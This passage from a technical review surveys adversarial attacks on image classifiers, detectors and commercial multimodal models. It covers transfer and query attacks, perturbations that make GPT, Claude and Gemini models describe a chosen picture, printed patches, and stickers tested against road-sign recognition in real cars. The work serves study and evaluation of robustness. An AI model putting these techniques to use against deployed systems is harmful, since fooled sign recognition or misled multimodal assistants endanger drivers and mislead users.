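| FGSM | one long step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | ten short steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| DIM | adds random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% |
| Admix | mixes in a little of another picture | 100% | 61.1% |
| L2T | learns which transformations to combine | 99.5% | 85.5% |
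| MEF | looks for a flat maximum of the loss | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| OPS | combines transformations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% |

I-FGSM, the basic iterative method, succeeds twice as often as FGSM on the substitute, ResNet-50, but clearly less often on other networks. Its short steps follow the local curvature of ResNet-50's loss, which other networks don't share.

Momentum smooths the path. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same L1 norm, and steps along the signs of the total:

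$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t, y)\|_1}.$$

The constant μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. A direction that appears in only one gradient mostly cancels out, while one that keeps recurring builds up.

Input transformations also help a perturbation transfer from the substitute to the target. If the attacker resizes or shifts the picture before computing each gradient, a perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions stops working on the substitute, so the attacker has to find one that works despite the change. A flat maximum of the loss helps because the loss stays high around it, so a small difference between the two models matters less.

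Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones. They attribute this to earlier comparisons that left out strong competitors. Their own comparison gives each attack the same number of steps but not the same amount of computation, since many of the leading methods compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step. They recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses.

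An ensemble attack adds up the loss over several substitutes, so that a quirk of one model counts for less. In the same benchmark, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fooled four vision transformers 22.8% of the time on average. With three more convolutional networks as substitutes, the average rose to 54.4%, although none of the four was a transformer. (The label-only attacks that borrow directions from substitutes also did best when at least one resembled the real model.)

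Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a successful attack, which can inflate the success rates for defended models. An adversarially trained network mislabeled about 40% of the images under even the weakest attacks, but most of these were probably images that it misclassifies even without an attack.

### Why a chosen label transfers less often

A perturbation that excludes the true label only has to push the image out of one region, and each model may then make a different mistake. Forcing a label requires moving the image into the right region of a model that the attacker has never seen. If a substitute for the two-pixel classifier wrongly assigned C to images with a dark second pixel, an attack aimed at C would darken that pixel, and the real classifier would still return A however far the attack went.

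Several attacks in the benchmark were tested for both goals, again using images perturbed on ResNet-50 against the seven other undefended networks. The chosen-class versions ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

| Attack | Excludes the true label | Forces a chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| BFA (disrupts internal features) | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks of the image) | 84.5% | 27.0% |
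| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |

A method's rank on one goal is a poor guide to its rank on the other. L2T avoids the general collapse in performance, and it also beats all the benchmark's methods built specifically to force a chosen label.

Part of the difficulty is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the substitute becomes confident in the target. Once the substitute gives the target a probability of 99%, the gradient on the target's logit is a hundredth of its full strength, although the perturbation may need to go much further to fool another model. The logit attack maximises the target's logit, z_t, directly, so this gradient stays constant, and it runs for hundreds of steps. On the seven networks it averages 14.6%. A version that rescales the logits by the gap between the top two does about as well (14.4%), and one based on the Poincaré distance reaches 6.4%.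 CFM, which mixes the altered image's internal features with those of clean pictures, works much better, at 47.6%. So preventing the attack from fitting the substitute too closely seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

Averages that include the substitutes can hide a failure to transfer. In Wang and colleagues' results, the plain ensemble attack with four substitutes has an average chosen-class success rate of 26.2%, but nearly all of that comes from the substitutes themselves. The average on the four transformers is 0.6%. On the adversarially trained network, every method but one scored 0.3% or less. The exception, OPS, scored 45.2% there but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, which looks like an error.

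Stopping an attack too early can also make chosen-class transfer look harder than it is. Researchers had usually allowed 40 steps. When Suya and colleagues ran one attack with momentum and random resizing for longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and the longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a competing attack. The attack had fooled its substitutes almost immediately, so an attacker can't use success on them to decide when to stop. On an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the success rate of an excluded-class attack peaked after about ten steps and then declined, even though the loss on the substitutes kept rising.

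### Generous assumptions and easy images

Most of the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues reviewed assume a substitute trained on the same data as the real model, or very similar data. An outsider attacking a commercial service rarely has such data, and usually has plenty of loosely related pictures from the internet instead. They found no attack designed for that situation. Reported success rates are much lower in studies that remove the overlap between the two models' training data.

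Attacks through scores assume that the model returns a score for every class, but commercial services usually return only the top few. Only one attack in the review, a version of NES, was designed for this case. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it and tested chosen-class attacks with only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat NES. A label-only attack that ignored the score mostly did better than both, so existing methods were evidently making poor use of the extra information.

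Comparisons can also favor a new attack by giving it resources that its rivals lack. ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but it used four substitute models to choose its directions, while Square Attack had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes through a simple method. They first tried a transferred perturbation on each image, then ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed.

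| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | yes | 100% | 117 |

Easy images also distort the average query counts. In a test on the network Inception-v3, Square Attack changed the label of about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback. Random noise was enough for those images, so they don't measure how well the search works. If 35 images out of 100 need one query each and the other 65 need 1,000, the average is about 650, even though every image that required a search needed 1,000.

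Suya and colleagues therefore recommend testing with chosen labels, smaller budgets and adversarially trained models. When they halved the budget to 8/255, the success rates of some attacks fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. Against an adversarially trained network, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points, a gap that was not visible in the easier settings.

### Forcing a description on commercial models

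A multimodal language model accepts pictures along with text and answers in words, so there is no fixed list of labels to choose from. The attacker picks a target picture instead and tries to make the model describe the source picture as if it were the target. The substitutes are usually freely available image encoders such as CLIP's, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features. If φ is a substitute's encoder and x_tar the target picture, the basic attack minimises

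$$1 - \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \phi(x_{tar})\big)$$

within the budget, summed over the substitutes. The commercial model plays no part until the perturbation is finished.

To judge whether an attack succeeded, researchers ask the attacked model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A second language model then scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) count a score of at least 0.5 from GPT-4o as a success. They take such a score to mean that the descriptions share a main subject.

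Their attack also matches the features of small patches, so that local details of the target carry over. At each step it averages the gradients for five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance. With five substitutes, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255, it had these success rates on 1,000 pairs of pictures:

| Company | Earlier models | Newer models, tested in August 2026 |
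|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

The average over the five newer models is 66.7%. The GPT-5.6 models were somewhat harder to attack than their predecessors, but newer models are not consistently harder to attack. Another attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

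Jia and colleagues used a smaller set of 100 pairs and the six earlier models to measure how much each component contributes. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the patch matching instead lowered it to 69.2%. The full attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models with all 1,000 pairs, so the smaller set was evidently easier, and the differences between versions are more informative than the success rates themselves.

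Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used only three CLIP encoders and averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models at the same budget, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Their 77.2% on GPT-5.4 was ten points higher than Jia and colleagues' result, but an older attack that both groups ran on GPT-5.4 also did eight points better in Nie and colleagues' tests, so the comparison doesn't settle which attack is better.

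The attack matches features from several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. To test this choice, the researchers passed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models, and compared which photographs each layer represents as similar. Agreement between the substitute and the attacked model was often highest just before the final layer. This supports the idea that the attack works because separately built models organise pictures in similar ways, although outsiders can't make the same comparison for commercial models. The average success rate on six commercial models was 60.0% with a single CLIP encoder and 81.4% with all three encoders.

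Success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. On those six models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, the budget least likely to change what the picture means to people, rates ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5.

The similarity threshold matters even more. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a threshold of 0.9, where the best attack succeeded on 3.3% of pairs for GPT-5.2, 3.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. This threshold is probably too strict, since even two accurate descriptions of one photograph might not score 0.9. But the gap shows that a "success" at 0.5 usually means the model named roughly the subject the attacker intended, and seldom that it gave the intended description.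 Reaching 0.5 is a looser goal than forcing one label out of 1,000.

Longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from Nie and colleagues' attack, which succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The researchers also asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the altered pictures, a test that needs no similarity score. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones. The altered pictures clearly stopped the models from identifying what was shown, but a wrong answer to a question is closer to ruling out a label than to forcing a chosen one.

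## Making perturbations work on printed objects

An attacker who can't send a file to a classifier may still be able to change what its camera records, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The perturbation must then still work after being printed and photographed, and neither step reproduces pixel values exactly.

### What printers and cameras do to a perturbation

A printer can produce only a limited range of colours and replaces any colour outside that range with one inside it. Lighting then changes the brightness and tint of the print. From a distance or at an angle, several printed dots fall on one camera pixel, which averages them. The camera's processing then smooths and compresses the image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that the attacker controls only the object. Most digital perturbations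 also alter the background, which in a real scene changes whenever the camera moves.

Kurakin and colleagues tested some of these effects separately on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the images altered by FGSM or the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80% or 90% of the images altered by iterative methods.

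A brightness change shifts the picture and the perturbation together, so the pattern remains. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern whose neighbours have opposite signs nearly cancels out. For the two-pixel image, an attacker who wants the label C can blacken the first pixel, which gives (0, 0.5). A camera that blurs the two pixels together records (0.25, 0.25), which the classifier labels A again. An attacker who wants the label B can change the image to (0.65, 0.65), which the same blur leaves unchanged.

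### Rephotographed prints

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues also ran the full test by printing altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographing the sheets with a phone, and cropping the pictures automatically using QR codes in the corners. They used 102 photographs for each method and budget. The table gives the share of successful perturbations that stopped working after printing and photographing, meaning that the classifier again gave the correct label.

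| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61% | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Basic iterative method | 72% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 82% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

The iterative methods find finer patterns, which work better in digital files but worse when printed. Using only images that the network had misclassified with high confidence did not help these methods. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the share of the basic iterative method's images that stopped fooling the network after printing rose from 40% to 60%, probably because the high confidence depended on exact pixel values.

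Although one method aimed at a chosen class, the researchers counted only whether the classifier returned the true label, so the experiment measures success at ruling out that label. They did not control lighting or angle, but they took every photograph indoors and roughly head-on, so the results provide little evidence about oblique or distant views.

A faint pattern can survive if the attack accounts for the printer and camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

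This attack computes its loss on a photograph of the printed image, then updates the image file as if printing had changed nothing. The network's accuracy on the photographs often fell to zero, although the same files worked poorly as attacks before printing. Markers on the sheet again allowed the photographs to be cropped precisely, but a camera on the street would have no such markers.

### Strong changes in a small area

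Most physical attacks make a strong, visible change to a small area instead of a faint change to the whole image. In the earlier example of a 224 × 224 colour image and a logit whose weights average 0.01 in size, a faint pattern of 8/255 over the whole image can shift the logit by 47. A patch that covers a tenth of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 can shift it by 75, and errors of a few storage steps hardly affect the patch's effect.

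In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, confined the perturbation to printed eyeglass frames and attacked face recognition. They pursued both goals, under the names "dodging" (any wrong identity) and "impersonation" (one chosen person). Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of people:

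| Wearer | Chosen person | Success |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian woman | Middle Eastern man | 88% |
| White man | the actress Milla Jovovich | 87.87% |
| Middle Eastern man | the actor Clive Owen | 16.13% |

The researchers trained two classifiers for these tests, one to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both training sets had to include the wearers, since a classifier always misidentifies people it wasn't trained to recognise. Three wearers are too few to estimate how often such glasses would work for other people. Eykholt and colleagues also point out that pose, distance and lighting varied little in the tests.

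### Penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, credit Sharif's group with introducing two penalties that many later attacks add to the loss. The first, the non-printability score, compares each colour c in the perturbation with a list of printable colours q₁, q₂ and so on:

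$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{c} \prod_{k} |c - q_k|.$$

The product is zero if c matches any colour on the list. Suppose a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel at 0.5 then gives a product of 0, one at 0.7 gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and one at 1 gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

The second penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

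Here a and b are the differences between a pixel's value and those of its neighbours to the right and below. In a single row of pixels, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. Both contain the same amount of white, but blur destroys the first much sooner. The total variation and printability penalties are both still in use. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) combines total variation with a simpler printability score, which is just the distance to a printable colour.

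### Expectation over Transformation

These penalties make a pattern easier to reproduce but do not prepare it for different angles or lighting. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to show that physical attacks could survive realistic changes of view. Shortly before, also in 2017, researchers had argued that such attacks rarely would, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

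Let v be one possible view, a function that turns the attacker's picture x′ into what the classifier receives. It may rotate, shrink, darken or add noise. The attacker chooses a distribution V of such views and wants the label t in as many of them as possible. That share gives no useful gradient, so EOT replaces it with the average log-probability of t:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[\ln p_t(v(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[d(v(x'),\, v(x))\big].$$

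𝔼 is the average over views. The second term penalises the visible difference d from the original, also measured after the transformation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without this penalty, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average loss for t.

Nobody can average over every possible view, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. EOT therefore draws a few views at random, averages their gradients, takes a step, and draws new views for the next one:

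$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[\ln p_t(v(x'))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \ln p_t(v_i(x')).$$

Each gradient has to pass back through its view. If the view is linear, v(x) = Ax + b, the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the transpose of A. The same rule applies to computer renderings of solid objects as well as to flat pictures, because each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus the background.

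Turning the two-pixel image upside down swaps its pixels and gives a second view. Suppose the attacker wants the label B and may change the pixels by a total of 0.3 (an L1 budget). For the upright view alone, the best choice is again to put the whole change into the second pixel.

| Altered image | B's logit, upright | B's logit, upside down | Average loss for B | Views labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
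| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.919 | 1 of 2 |
| (0.65, 0.65) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.916 | 2 of 2 |

A's logit is 0 throughout, so B wins only where its logit is positive. With the first image, B wins comfortably in one view and loses in the other. With the second, B wins narrowly in both. B's average logit is 0.05 for both images, but EOT chooses the second because B's average log-probability is higher. Raising B's logit in the view where it is already high increases the log-probability less than lowering it by the same amount in the other view decreases it.

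Robustness to more views usually requires a larger perturbation. A total change of 0.25 is enough to reach B upright, but reaching B both upright and upside down takes 0.286. Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern in real pictures. They also note that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. If the distribution is too wide, no perturbation works.

### The turtle and the baseball

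Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT digitally. They perturbed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs towards a random target label, then rotated, resized, shifted, lightened or darkened the results and added noise. On average, the network returned the target label for 96.4% of these views. For ten 3D models with 20 targets each, the average was 83.4%, and results varied much more between attempts.

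They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". The printer's colours were inaccurate and varied between prints. A fixed list of printable colours would not have solved this, so the researchers treated colour error as another random transformation, allowing for shifts of up to 0.15 in each colour channel, nearly five times a budget of 8/255. The table covers 100 photographs of each object.

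| Object | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

An attacker who wanted only to rule out the true label would therefore have succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing did not cause the errors.

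The researchers chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects, and they say these were not a random sample. They tested only two printed objects, on one network whose weights they knew. Eykholt and colleagues object that the prints were small replicas instead of existing full-sized objects, and that simulated transformations may miss some physical effects.

### A patch for any scene

The turtle's pattern belongs to one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to make a sticker that forces a chosen label on almost any scene. If A(p, x, l, v) is the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l after the transformation v, they solve

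$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,v,\,l}\big[\ln p_t(A(p, x, l, v))\big].$$

The average now also covers different pictures and locations, so the patch, like the universal perturbations described earlier, has to work whatever the rest of the image contains. Pixels inside the patch can change by any amount.

In the two-pixel image, a white patch over the second pixel forces B whenever the first pixel is brighter than about 0.17. A black patch over the first pixel forces C on x, but no patch over the second pixel can, because C's logit doesn't depend on that pixel. The best patch and its effect therefore depend on its position, and a patch that must work anywhere has to be stronger or larger.

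Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is more prominent to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to label the most prominent one. They also argue that the patch often doesn't need to be invisible, since many systems run without a person checking each picture, and people who notice a patch may take it for art.

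"Adversarial Patch" describes a patch trained on five ImageNet networks to force the label "toaster". Each patch size was tested at random locations on 400 photographs, and the patch worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. A patch trained on four of the networks also transferred to the fifth. All of these tests used digital image files rather than printed patches.

The physical test was only a demonstration. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers give no success rate over many photographs, angles or lighting conditions, and they didn't optimise the patch for printing. The sticker also worked on a phone app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

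### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues altered real road signs and tested classifiers on them from many distances and angles. Their method also averages the loss over views, but some of these are photographs of real signs, which capture effects that a simulation may miss. A mask confines the change to parts of the sign, and the loss includes the non-printability score. They shaped some masks like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

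The stationary tests covered 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, a phone on a moving car filmed the sign, and the researchers classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the sign | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a full-size stop-sign poster | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
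| Stickers that look like graffiti words | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers on a stop sign, second classifier | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | Stop | 73.3% | not tested |

Each stationary test used 15 combinations, so one changed outcome moves the result by almost seven percentage points. In the right-turn test, the four attempts that missed the chosen label still produced a wrong label, so the excluded-class success rate was 100%. In another test, a sticker made a standard ImageNet network label a coffee mug "cash machine" in 71.4% of views, and the network did not label it a mug in any view.

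The researchers built both road-sign classifiers themselves, and the first distinguished only 17 signs. They did not control the light, drove in a straight line at no more than 20 mph, and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the stickers forced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, and ruled out the excluded class 90% and 100% of the time.

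A car's camera images aren't cropped by hand, so the car has to find the sign with a detector, a model that locates objects as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt's group later extended the method to attack a standard detector, so the 2017 finding shows a limit of the original stickers but doesn't show that detectors are immune.

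### Measuring what a printer can produce

A list of printable colours is useful only if it matches the printer being used. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the one requested. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, on which a difference of 1 is barely visible.

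*TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, also measures the colour error, but trains a small network on a photographed colour board to predict how each colour will look in print. The attack then optimises the patch's predicted appearance. Without this step, the patches generally lost their effect when printed.

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much weaker an attack becomes when it can use only the measured colours. They designed two sets of vehicle-roof decals, differing only in their permitted colours, to hide the vehicles from models that analyse aerial pictures. The table gives success rates in rendered scenes, each averaged over three optimisation runs. The first three models label every pixel, and the last is a detector.

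| Model | Evenly spaced colours | Measured printer colours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The restriction helped against some models and hurt against others. The first set of decals has an advantage in this comparison that it wouldn't have on a real roof, because the rendered scenes show colours the printer can't produce.

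It is surprising that fewer colours ever help. Further tests on SegFormer-B0 counted against Shrestha and colleagues' suspicion that duller colours guide the search towards coarse patterns that survive the camera. Palettes that matched the measured one in size but were as vivid as the evenly spaced one did just as well. Three palettes that matched the measured one in size, lightness and vividness, but used different hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The choice of hues evidently matters, but nobody knows why. Each palette had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

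Requiring the decal to work in every view weakened the attack more than limiting its colours to the available inks did. A decal optimised for a single picture, with free choice of colours, made SegFormer-B0 miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A decal optimised for all vehicles and views made it miss 6.5% on the same pictures.

A physical test was too small to settle whether the decals work in print. The researchers photographed printed decals on toy vehicles, and all 21 attempts within the simulated range of altitudes failed. If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. The simulation had predicted a lower rate, 12.1%, so the test does not contradict it.

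### Designing for distance and angle

Fine detail disappears as the camera moves away. In the aerial simulation, the printable decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres. Bagley and colleagues address this by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which keep their colour when the camera averages neighbouring pixels. Their method groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and adjusts the shapes and colours of the groups during the search, whereas total variation only softens transitions.

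Their patches hid people from detectors better than earlier designs, both in digital images and in front of a camera. For the camera tests, they displayed the patches on a screen beside life-sized cardboard figures so they could repeat each pose and distance exactly. These tests therefore measured the effects of distance and angle, but not of printing.

Angle can matter more than distance. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) put printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 305 times. The patches were meant to make a vision transformer predict a chosen label. For comparison, they also pasted the same patches into pictures digitally and adjusted them for each view, as many evaluations do.

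| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Digital overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |

The overlay method predicted a 60% success rate for patches seen close up and from the side, but these patches almost never worked. Between 1 and 3 metres, however, patches seen at equally steep angles did better than those seen head-on. With only seven objects, the groups may contain different mixes of easy and hard ones, so the table is better evidence against the overlay method than for any general rule about angles.

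Yuan and Zhang also compared the components of patch design in reconstructed 3D scenes. Averaging over realistic changes of view made patches work from a wider range of positions, while the printability and smoothness penalties mainly changed how they looked. The comparison can't show whether the printability penalty is worthwhile, because the patches were rendered rather than printed.

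## Tests on deployed systems and in uncontrolled conditions

A car that reads road signs relies on a detector, which has to find a sign before it can label it. In each frame, the detector proposes boxes that might contain an object, gives each box a score and a label, and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. Unlike a classifier, which must always return a label, a detector can return nothing. An attacker can therefore try to make it miss a real sign (a hiding attack) or report a sign that isn't there (a faking attack, usually called an "appearing attack").

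### Three attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They chose RP2, which extends Eykholt's stickers to detectors, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, because all three had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt attacks had success rates on the original models that were within three percentage points of the published rates or higher.

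Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two substitutes makes 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in steady afternoon sunlight. The attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

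| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two that worked hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but no attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. FTE, which had the best record of the three and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, failed on all four cars here.

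The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% somewhat overstates the difference, because the original papers mostly averaged over single camera frames while the car tests scored whole drives. Each combination was also run only three times. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

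### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. These three cars responded as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

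A hiding attack on such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign, while a faking attack has to work only once. Suppose the car has m chances to detect a sign, and the attack works at each one with probability x, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-x)^m.$$

If each of five independent attempts succeeds with probability x = 0.8, the sign stays hidden in all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Faking a sign takes only one success, so it fails with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

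| Success at each chance | Number of chances | Sign stays hidden | Fake sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |

An attack meant to hide a sign can fail because it works poorly at just one distance. If it works 90%, 90% and 10% of the time at three distances, its average success rate is 63%, but it hides the sign at all three only 8% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

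The researchers printed the stickers, measured their success outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, and used a version of this formula to predict the result for a whole drive at 25 to 35 mph. In the table, "own model" is the detector each attack was designed on, and "other models" is an average over six other detectors.

| Attack | Own model, average over distances | Own model, whole drive | Other models, average over distances | Other models, whole drive |
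|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE do better over a whole drive on models they weren't designed for, although their averages over distance are lower there. On the model it was designed for, each attack does poorly at some distances (FTE works only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres), and the formula for a whole drive gives these low rates heavy weight.

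SIB also has a faking version. On the model used to build the attack, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often as the faking version in single frames. Over a whole drive, however, faking succeeded more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On other models, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%. Making a detector report a particular sign can thus be easier than making it miss one, whereas forcing a chosen label on a classifier is usually harder than excluding the true one. But the faking attack has more freedom, since it uses a whole printed poster, while the hiding attack only adds stickers to an existing sign.

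The formula's weak point is its assumption that the outcomes are independent. Frames taken a metre apart look much alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcome were the same at every chance, hiding and faking would both succeed with probability x, however many chances there were. Outcomes for real cars presumably fall between fully independent and identical.

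The low speed of the car tests probably made hiding harder. Suppose a sign is visible for 30 metres, the car needs half a second to memorise it, and the attack works 90% of the time at each chance. At 30 mph the car gets about 4.5 chances and the formula gives the attack a 62% success rate. At 5 mph it gets 27 chances, and the rate falls to 6%. (The independence assumption is also at its worst at 5 mph, so the true effect of speed is likely to be smaller.)

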